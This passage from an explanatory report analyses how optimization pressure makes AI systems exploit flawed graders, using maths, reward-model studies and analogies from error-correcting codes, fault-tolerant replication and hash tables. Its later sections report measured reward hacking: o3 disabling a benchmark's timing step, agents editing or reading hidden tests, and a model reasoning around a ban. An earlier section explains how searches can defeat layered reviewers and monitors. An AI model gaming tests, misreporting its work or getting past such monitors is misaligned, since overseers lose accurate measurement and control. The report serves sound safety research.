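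That comparison also suggests a limit to the argument. Rocket engineers can ignore gravitational waves even when they optimize a design strongly, since no design scores noticeably better because of the omission. Small errors matter when options that exploit them score well, and this has to be shown for each error.

### The best of n attempts

The simplest form of selection is to generate n outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Researchers call this *best-of-n sampling*, and developers use it both in training and when a model answers users. Suppose that a fraction e of a model's outputs fool the grader and that each of these outscores every honest output. One attempt avoids them with probability 1 − e, and n independent attempts all avoid them with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The selected output is therefore an exploit with probability

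P(exploit) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

For an exploit that turns up once in a million outputs, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts | Chance that the selected output is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Selecting one attempt out of a million takes about 20 bits of selection, because each bit halves the number of candidates and 20 halvings reduce a million to about one. An exploit a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many attempts to find, but only about ten more bits.

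Researchers usually measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs from P, where P is the distribution after selection and Q is the original. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a developer keeps sampling until an output falls in some set. The KL divergence is then −log of the chance that a single sample falls in that set. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. Both results are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

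That formula is only an upper limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the distribution never moves by more than one bit, however large n becomes. Selection on the coding agent's score is limited in the same way. Every passing attempt earns a 1, so once a search reliably finds a passing attempt, further attempts add no selection.

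Unlike best-of-n sampling, training changes the model between rounds. If an exploit starts at one output in a million and each round doubles its odds, 20 rounds bring it to about 50%. The first appearance takes longest, because training cannot reinforce something the model has never done. In the 320,000 attempts of the earlier example, an exploit this rare has a 27% chance of appearing at least once.

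### The covariance rule

The best-of-n case assumes that exploits outscore everything else, but a more general rule covers any score. Let each output y have an initial probability p₀(y) and a score s(y). Selection multiplies each probability by e^(b·s(y)), then rescales them all to sum to 1. The number b measures the selection pressure. Setting b = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while a large b puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that the policy that maximizes r − βK, the objective OpenAI intended for its story experiment, is the original policy reweighted in this way, with b = 1/β.

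Now let V equal 1 if an output violates some assumption and 0 if it does not. The probability of a violation under pressure b is

P_b(V) = A/Z, where A = Σ p₀(y) V(y) e^(b·s(y)) and Z = Σ p₀(y) e^(b·s(y)).

Differentiating with respect to b puts an extra factor s(y) into each sum. The quotient rule then gives

dP_b(V)/db = A′/Z − (A/Z)(Z′/Z) = E_b[V·s] − E_b[V]·E_b[s] = Cov_b(V, s).

The probability of a violation therefore rises at a rate equal to the covariance between violation and score under the current distribution. Evolutionary biologists use a similar relation, in which natural selection spreads a trait at a rate that depends on its covariance with reproductive success.

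Because V is either 0 or 1, the covariance can be rewritten as

P_b(V) × (1 − P_b(V)) × (E_b[s | violated] − E_b[s | holds]).

The last factor is the gain from the definition of a loaded assumption. An assumption is loaded if this factor is positive and protected if it is negative. It is neutral if the whole covariance is zero, either because violations score the same as other outputs or because all outputs or none violate the assumption, as with the asteroid and the data centre.

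Selection can make a violation more common even if the violation doesn't cause high scores, because the rule concerns correlation. For example, if careless programming produces both inaccurate comments and failed tests, selecting for passing tests will also make the comments more accurate, even though the tests don't check them.

The covariance can also change sign as the pressure grows. Suppose that every honest output scores 0.5 and that 1% of outputs tamper with the tests. Nine out of ten tampering attempts break the test runner and score 0, while the tenth scores 1. Tampering averages only 0.1, so weak selection makes it rarer, and its share falls to 0.6% at b = 2.2. Above that point, the remaining tampering scores better on average than honest work, because selection has removed most of the failed attempts. The share is back at 1% when b reaches 4.4, then climbs to 13% at b = 10 and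 96% at b = 20. A developer who tested this agent under light pressure would correctly find that training discouraged tampering, but that finding would not hold under strong pressure.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

When exploits and honest solutions score the same, the outcome depends on how often the model produces each. Suppose both score 1 and failures score 0, as in the coding agent's training. Let h be the initial share of honest solutions and x the initial share of exploits. Reweighting multiplies both shares by the same factor, e^b, so their ratio never changes. Strong selection removes only the failures, which leaves exploits with a share of x/(h + x).

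On an easy task, 20% of attempts might be honest solutions and 0.1% exploits. After strong selection, about 0.5% of the remaining attempts are exploits (0.1/20.1). On a hard task, the same model might find an honest solution in only 0.001% of attempts and still exploit the tests in 0.1%. After strong selection, 99% of the remaining attempts are exploits (0.1/0.101). The two cases have the same grader and the same initial rate of exploits, and differ only in how often honest work succeeds.

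This effect is more gradual when a developer keeps the best of a limited number of attempts. With 64 attempts at the hard task, usually none pass and all score 0, so the selected output is an exploit only about 6% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it is an exploit 63% of the time. Extra attempts at a hard problem can therefore raise the pass rate mostly through exploits, while the model appears to be getting better at the problem.

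Even with a better grader, most solutions that pass on the hard task can be exploits. If the new grader gives a 0 to nine out of ten exploits that used to pass, exploits on the easy task fall from 0.5% to 0.05% of what passes. On the hard task, they fall only from 99% to 91%, because the remaining exploits still outnumber honest solutions ten to one. To bring that share below 1%, the grader would have to catch all but about one in 10,000 of the exploits that used to pass.

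An exact tie between exploits and honest solutions is also unstable. If exploits score higher by even a small amount δ, their odds against honest solutions grow by a factor of e^(bδ), and under enough pressure they dominate on easy tasks as well. If they score lower by δ, their odds shrink by the same factor. Garrabrant's threshold example has the same structure, with the difference between 0.499 and 0.501 in place of the small difference in score. All of these shares are invented, and how often current models exploit their graders has to be measured.

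### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards so that one might catch what another misses. A coding agent's edits might have to get past a set of tests, a second model that reviews the code, and a monitor that watches the agent's commands. If each safeguard independently fails on 1% of inputs, all three fail together on one input in a million (0.01³). This multiplication is valid for faults that no search selects for, as long as the failures really are independent. Even then, a service that handles ten million inputs a day should expect about ten joint failures among them.

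A search can look for the one input in a million that defeats all three safeguards. If it tries inputs at random and the only feedback is whether all three have failed, the best-of-n formula applies, and a million tries have a 63% chance of finding one.

Partial credit makes the search much easier. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail on 1% of inputs, an input scores one point for each safeguard it gets past, and the selection pressure b is such that e^b = 99. Each safeguard's odds of failing rise from 1:99 to 1:1, so all three fail together on 12.5% of the selected inputs. If an input scored a point only for getting past all three, the same pressure would raise joint failure from one in a million to about one in 10,000. An attacker who sees a separate result from each safeguard, and can change one part of an input without disturbing the others, may also be able to defeat the safeguards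 one at a time. That takes about 300 tries, 100 for each safeguard, compared with a million to defeat all three at once.

Selection also puts pressure on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that one input in 10,000 defeats all three through a shared weakness, perhaps because the reviewing model and the monitor come from the same original model and the tests do not cover that part of the program. Such inputs account for only a hundredth of each safeguard's 1% failure rate, so testing the safeguards one by one would hardly reveal them. But they make joint failure a hundred times more likely than multiplying the three failure rates would predict, and a search will find them first. The seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's dialogue have the same problem.

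### Measured curves for reward models

The calculations so far treat a violation as something that either happens or does not, but many graders fail by degrees. For example, developers train a *reward model*, a neural network, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its predictions as the score. The reward model never tracks what people want exactly, so the practical question is how far one can optimize against it before the answers get worse.

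Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, preferring the answer it scored higher in each pair. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

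The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is d², this return happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results of a run with 60,000 (about 10 nats).

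Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the decline in the gold score. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used much more of it than best-of-n for the same gain.

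Two kinds of error probably contribute to the curves. If the proxy's score is true quality X plus independent random noise Z, selecting for a high score partly selects for high noise. When both are normally distributed, each additional point of proxy score brings Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of quality on average, so with equal variances half of each apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind shrinks the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to selection favoring answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if most long answers in the training data were good, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

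The distribution of the errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors whose extreme values are very rare (light-tailed) with errors that occasionally take enormous values (heavy-tailed). If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, stronger selection can improve quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, almost every extreme score is due to an extreme error, and in the limit selected outputs are no better on average than unselected ones. A penalty on drift doesn't reliably help in that case, because a policy can greatly raise its average score by occasionally producing an enormously overrated output, which hardly changes its overall distribution.

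Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score unusually highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of drift and raised reward by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails requires error and quality to be independent, and the researchers think they probably aren't in practice.

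Later work has found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the judgments of the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection at the time of use. For selection at the time of use, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection must lower quality, and proposes a way to choose how much to apply.

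The amount of selection developers can safely apply against a grader depends on how much they know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Selection beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as much data therefore raises the safe amount of selection by only about 2.3 nats, and doubling that amount requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

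They tested the part of this formula that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across proxy sizes, selection methods and label noise levels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of these settings, so the square root is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow. The experiment reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one, and used no human judgments.

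Better data cannot remove the problem entirely. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise its average score while lowering the true score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that over the full range of policies this requires one of the two scores to be constant. The exception is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true score does. Any realistic proxy can therefore be hacked by some policy, though a given search may not reach that policy.

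Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that always finds the policy with the highest proxy score. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Random actions by this agent would do little harm, since even writing a change that the operators will accept takes considerable skill. A very capable agent that scores points for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. It would therefore be safe to assume that the simulator reflects the real grid only if the agent were incompetent.

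They prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to be safe under such an agent. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For the coding agent, they estimate millions or billions of terabytes. The estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a threshold value of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for optimizing an arbitrary objective, and outcomes that are each attainable one time in a million, their formula gives only about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others.

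The same paper shows that an agent under limited pressure can do better than a baseline agent that ignores its objective. Given any information about people's preferences, however little, some proxy and some level of pressure will beat that baseline, provided that some of the baseline policies are better than others. The theorem does not give a way to find that level, which presumably changes with the agent and the task.

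It is less clear how the curves change as the optimized model becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that this experiment covered only two sizes. It also cites work in which more capable agents often earned higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the trends might no longer hold once models could. In the best-of-n formula, a model that works out how to fool its grader has a much larger e before any selection begins. If e is 10% instead of one in a million, ten attempts give a 65% chance that the selected output is an exploit.

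## What random and deliberate faults cost in other fields

Engineers in several older fields have worked out how much more it takes to withstand faults that an opponent chooses than random faults. Their systems are simpler than a trained AI system, so they can often prove the answer or measure it directly.

### Checksums and keyed codes

When a computer sends or stores a file, it usually adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the file if the results differ. A common checksum, CRC-32, treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It catches every error confined to 32 consecutive bits. After heavier random corruption, all 2³² possible remainders are about equally likely, so about one error in 4.3 billion goes undetected. Engineers use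 such figures to choose checksums. Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations*, estimated the probability of undetected errors to help select a code for storage traffic.

An opponent can defeat CRC-32 every time. Because the arithmetic has no carries, flipping a particular bit of the data flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the message contains. The digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text, so someone who can alter a payment message can change 100 pounds to 900 by flipping that bit and the matching bits of the checksum. An opponent who cannot change the checksum can instead change 32 consecutive bits elsewhere in the message so that the old checksum still matches.

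A *keyed code* prevents this by mixing a secret number, the key, into the calculation. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on cooperation among computers when some are faulty, gives a simple example. The message M is a number smaller than P, a power of two, the key K is a random odd number, and the code is M × K mod P (the remainder after dividing by P). A machine that malfunctions at random and does not have K is about as likely to produce the right code as a random guess.

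A person who sees a single message with its code may be able to work out the key. If P = 16, M = 3 and the code is 5, then K must be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves 5 when divided by 16. Lamport and colleagues treat this case separately, under the heading "Malicious Intelligence", and refer the reader to cryptography. Cryptographers design keyed codes such as HMAC so that even someone who has seen many messages and their codes cannot forge another. A random guess at a 32-bit code is still right once in 4.3 billion tries, so designers use longer codes. Trying every 128-bit code at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Keyed codes require some extra computation and a few more bytes, and designers must get the same secret to both ends.

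### Noisy channels

An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to a message for the receiver to repair errors, whereas a checksum only detects them. The code's *rate* is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, so sending every bit three times has a rate of 1/3. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) describes two traditional models of the errors. In Claude Shannon's model, a random process with known probabilities flips the bits. In Richard Hamming's model, any pattern of flips may occur, up to a limit on their number, so a code must handle the worst pattern.

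Suppose a sender repeats each bit of a 100-bit message 100 times, and the receiver takes the majority value of each bit's copies. If each transmitted bit flips at random with probability 10%, the chance that at least half of the copies of a given bit flip is less than one in 10²³. But an opponent who can choose which 10% of the 10,000 transmitted bits to flip gets 1,000 flips, and needs only 51 to reverse any bit of the message. Sending more copies doesn't help, because the number of flips the opponent gets grows in proportion.

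Better codes spread each message bit over the whole transmission. Shannon showed that when bits flip at random with probability p, the highest achievable rate is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). When p is 10%, this rate is about 0.53.

Against an opponent, the receiver can be sure of the message only if any two codewords (valid transmissions) differ in more than 2pn of their n places. Otherwise the opponent could flip half of the places where two codewords differ, leaving the receiver unable to choose between them. One way to build such a code is to pick codewords one at a time, crossing out every sequence within 2pn flips of each. Each pick crosses out roughly 2^(nH(2p)) of the 2ⁿ possible sequences, so there is room for about 2^(n(1 − H(2p))) codewords. This guarantees a rate of 1 − H(2p), known as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, which is about 0.28 when the opponent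 may flip 10% of the bits. The best possible rate is unknown, but it is provably at most about 0.47, so some loss compared with random errors is unavoidable.

With 25% random flips, the achievable rate is still 0.19. If an opponent chooses which 25% of the bits to flip, any two codewords must differ in more than half of their places to guarantee correct decoding. In any one place, at most M²/4 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs among M codewords can differ, so the average pair differs in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of the places, which is barely more than half when M is large. A block of 1,000 bits can therefore have at most 501 codewords, enough for a message of about nine bits, and the rate falls towards zero as the block gets longer.

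### An opponent with limited computing power

Independent random flips are often a poor model of nature too. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) points out that errors in real channels commonly come in bursts, which Shannon's model makes unlikely. Engineers can deal with bursts by shuffling the bits in a fixed order before sending them, so that the errors are scattered once the receiver undoes the shuffle. The order can be public because where a burst of static falls doesn't depend on it, but an opponent would use it to choose which bits to corrupt.

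Lipton's *A new approach to information theory* (1994) proposed a model between the two extremes, in which the opponent chooses errors deliberately but has limited computing power. If the sender and receiver share a secret, the sender can shuffle the bits in a secret order and flip a secret, random-looking selection of them. The opponent sees what looks like random bits and cannot tell which places matter. Once the receiver undoes the shuffle, the errors fall in random places, and a code designed for random flips can correct them. According to *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity* (2015), Lipton showed that a shared secret restores Shannon's rate against such an opponent.

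| Share of bits flipped | Random flips | Opponent, no secret | Computationally limited opponent, shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | Between 0.28 and 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

The limit on the opponent's computing power matters when the sender and receiver stretch a short shared secret into a long stream of random-looking bits, because a powerful enough opponent might be able to tell those bits from truly random ones. If the two share truly random bits, no limit is needed, as the coding theorist Venkatesan Guruswami notes in the slides *Bridging Shannon and Hamming*.

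The scheme in *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise*, by Silvio Micali and colleagues, needs no shared secret. The sender signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The receiver lists every message that could have led to the garbled transmission and keeps the one with a valid, current signature. An opponent who cannot forge signatures cannot make a false message pass this check. The method works at any error rate below 50%, but higher error rates require longer transmissions for the same message.

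Guruswami and Smith built codes that approach Shannon's rate without a secret key, provided the opponent must choose which bits to flip without seeing the transmission. If the opponent can see the transmission and flip more than 25% of the bits, even a computationally quite simple one can prevent any keyless code with a positive rate from reliably identifying the single message sent. Limiting the opponent's computing power is therefore not always enough to make deliberate errors as easy to correct as random ones, and the sender may also need a secret.

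### Machines that stop and machines that lie

Databases and other important services often run on several computers, called replicas, so that the service keeps working if some of them fail. The replicas have to agree, for example on the order of customers' transactions. In a *crash* fault, a machine simply stops. In a *Byzantine* fault, named after a story by Lamport and colleagues about an army with traitors among its generals, a machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to other machines. This can happen without malice, as when a faulty input unit sends a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1, an example Lamport and colleagues give.

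Suppose that up to f of a service's n replicas may fail, and that messages may be delayed, so nobody can tell a crashed replica from a slow one. The service must be able to act on n − f replies, since the others may never arrive. If replicas fail only by crashing, any two groups of n − f must share at least one member, so that the later group can learn what the earlier one decided. Two such groups share at least n − 2f members, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If faulty replicas may also send false messages, known as Byzantine faults, the shared members must include at least one that isn't faulty. Up to f of them may be faulty, so n − 2f must exceed f, and n must be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one fault therefore takes three replicas for crashes and four for Byzantine faults, while tolerating ten takes 21 and 31.

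These numbers depend on assumptions about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks in which a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it, or in which a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. The 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 rules apply to these networks. The researchers also compared them with networks whose timing is fully known or entirely unlimited:

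| Limits on delay and machine speed | Crash faults | Lying machines, unforgeable signatures | Lying machines, no signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Any number of faults | Any number of faults | 3f + 1 |
| Unknown, or valid only eventually | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| None | Impossible even for one fault | Impossible | Impossible |

Signatures help when the limits are known because they stop machines from misreporting one another's messages. Suppose machine A sends an order to B and C, and B tells C that A sent the opposite order. Without signatures, C cannot tell whether A or B is faulty, so three machines cannot tolerate one faulty machine. With signatures, B would have to forge A's signature to report an order A never sent.

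An attacker can also deliberately break the assumption that delays stay within known limits. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, warn that an attacker can slow down honest machines until the others classify them as faulty and expel them, which is generally easier than taking control of one. Their own system gives correct answers however long the delays are, and relies on timing only to keep making progress.

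Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for unsigned messages could send up to 3,024 messages to get ten machines, three of them traitors, to agree on one order, compared with six for four machines with one traitor. They concluded that protection against arbitrary faults inherently takes a lot of resources, and that the only way to use fewer is to make assumptions about the kind of failure. Castro and Liskov later developed a more efficient method. A file service they built with it was only 3% slower than a standard service with no replicas, though it needed more machines.

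### Hash tables and secret seeds

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets so that a program can find them quickly. A hash function calculates the bucket number from the item's label, called its key. Normally each bucket contains only a few items. If b buckets receive n random items, the chance that they all land in one bucket is (1/b)^(n−1), which is one in 10²⁷ for ten items and 1,000 buckets. When they do, the program must compare each new item with every earlier one, so n items take about n²/2 comparisons.

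Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, deliberately produced the worst case for a hash table, in which all the keys collide. They attacked the programming language Perl, whose hash function updates a 32-bit number with each character of a string. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 eight-letter strings that each return this number to its starting value of zero. Any combination of these strings also ends at zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³, or 97,336, strings that all collide.

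Inserting about 90,000 such strings took Perl 6,506 seconds. A second version of Perl with a different hash function needed less than two seconds for the same strings, and strings built to attack that version were harmless to the first. The slowdown therefore depended on choosing strings for a particular hash function. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders. It took 44.5 minutes to process about 64,000 chosen packets and 0.86 minutes for the same number of random ones. In a live test, chosen packets sent at less than dial-up modem speed made it miss 71% of its traffic, which would leave the network open to a second attack.

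The attack has three requirements. The attacker must know the hash function, be able to predict or supply the keys, and get enough of them into the table. The remedy that Crosby and Wallach recommend removes the first. When the program starts, it secretly chooses random numbers a₁ to aₖ and c, and hashes a key made of the numbers x₁ to xₖ as

h(x) = (a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ + c) mod p,

where p is a large prime. Two different keys x and y get the same value only if a₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + aₖ(xₖ − yₖ) is a multiple of p. Take a position where the keys differ. Whatever the other secret numbers are, exactly one of the p possible values of the secret number in that position produces a collision. Any pair of keys that the attacker picks in advance therefore collides with probability 1/p, as a random pair would, although reducing the result to a bucket number adds some ordinary collisions.

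In Crosby and Wallach's tests on data from main memory, a version of this function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the simplest function they tried. The slowdown matters less in a complete program, since hashing is only part of the work. In preliminary tests on two Perl scripts, another secretly seeded function of the same type changed the running time by at most about 10% in either direction.

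The guarantee holds only while the numbers stay secret. An attacker who inferred them, perhaps by timing the program's replies, could construct collisions again. Some designs limit the damage without any secret. Certain balanced trees stay fast for every input, and a DNS server (a program that looks up internet addresses) by Dan Bernstein stops searching a bucket after 100 entries.

### What sets the price, and where AI training differs

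In most of these cases, resisting an opponent adds a limited overhead: a few more bytes, a lower rate, one more machine for each fault, or a slower hash function. The overhead depends on what the opponent can do as well as on how many faults it may cause, and is much larger if the opponent can forge signatures or see the secret shuffle. Sometimes no amount of redundancy is enough, as with the unlimited opponent who may flip a quarter of the bits. Engineers can calculate the overhead because they need to bound only the opponent's abilities, whereas analysts of terrorism also have to guess what the opponent will choose to do.

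Secrecy can turn a deliberate fault back into a random one if the opponent must choose before knowing what the choice will affect. An attacker still chooses which keys to send to a hash table, but a secret random seed determines which of them collide. An opponent on a noisy channel still chooses which positions to corrupt, but a secret shuffle determines which parts of the message are in those positions.

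AI training lacks several features that make these results possible. A receiver has either recovered the message or not, but nobody has a complete definition of good code to check a coding agent against. The theorems also assume a limit on the opponent, such as corrupting at most 10% of the bits or f machines, while no comparable limit applies to the share of a grader's scores that a policy can corrupt. An agent that finds a way to rewrite the test file can do so on every task where the tests are exposed.

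The replication results also require that only a minority of machines be faulty. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and advise giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator to make that assumption plausible under attack. Four copies of the same reviewing model have the same weaknesses, so the 3f + 1 rule would not protect against an attack that exploits them.

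A grader's secrets are harder to keep during training because its scores depend on them. An attacker who chooses colliding strings in advance learns nothing about the hash seed, but a training algorithm receives a score for each of hundreds of thousands of attempts. If a hidden test affects the score, training can gradually favour whatever passes it, even though the agent never sees the test. How much secrecy helps depends on how much each score reveals about the secret.

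The comparison can also make AI training look more dangerous than it is. Hamming's opponent picks the most damaging errors available, while a training algorithm favours whatever scores well, which may do little damage. In this respect, training is closer to Lipton's opponent, which has limited computing time. But Lipton could state that limit precisely, and it is much harder to specify which exploits a training run cannot find.

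## Evidence from trained AI systems

If the distinction between loaded and neutral assumptions matters in practice, more capable AI systems should exploit their graders and escape confinement more often wherever that raises a score, while the chips they run on should keep failing at roughly the same rate. Researchers have measured grader exploitation repeatedly since 2025, mostly in coding agents, and incidents in the summer of 2026 tested assumptions about isolation. Published records of hardware faults are sparser. Very few of the comparisons change only one variable at a time.

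### How many graders have gaps

Gaps in graders are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a test in which three frontier models looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The models found exploits for 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the graders' code. Another model judged whether each exploit was real, and people audited its verdicts. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark for agents that work through a command line, 47 of the 89 tasks had an exploit. The true shares may well be higher, because the models could have missed exploits. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so repairing one gap left others open.

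An agent can also pass a task undeservedly without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate exploits, such as fetching the published source of the file under test, from incomplete work that a weak grader wrongly accepted. The distinction matters for judging an agent's conduct but less for predicting what training will produce, because both kinds of pass earn credit.

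### Measured rates of reward hacking

Some of the clearest early cases come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer time the program properly. On HCAST, a suite of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked more than 43 times as often, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it eventually hacked in every run.

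These counts are probably too low. METR looked for hacks in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the methods on runs of an older model, both found the same two hacks, the transcript reader alone found two others, and the score check alone found one more. METR also had no measurements of how often earlier models hacked, only an impression that o3 did so substantially more.

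Misunderstanding of the user's intention does not explain all of o3's hacks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, o3 answered no every time, although on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were acceptable. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for higher scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way, though it acknowledged that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

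*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes hacks easy to recognise by using only tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. It alters the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that counts certain numbers, while the altered test demands 3 where the right count is 2. Agents were told to follow the written task and to stop if a test conflicted with it, so every pass broke the instructions. The benchmark contains 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 programming puzzles, each in two versions. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a check that contradicts an existing one.

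Of the eight models, GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate on the repairs. It passed 76% of the repairs with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. The gap may be partly because agents could edit files and run commands in the repairs, whereas in the puzzles they could see the tests but had no tools. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents tools for the puzzles too, most models cheated more.

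By June 2026, reward hacking was distorting measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The 95% interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software, but cautioned that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect the rate.

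Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed a folder containing the solution and the grader's tests inside each of 89 command-line tasks, and had the system log every access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five different sets of instructions. Three of those sets, from no added instruction to an explicit ban, gave these rates of opening the files:

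| Model | No added instruction | General warning about hacking | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and programmers normally look through a project's files. After one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is harder to excuse, since it opened the files more often after a warning against unintended solutions. In one run with the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them.

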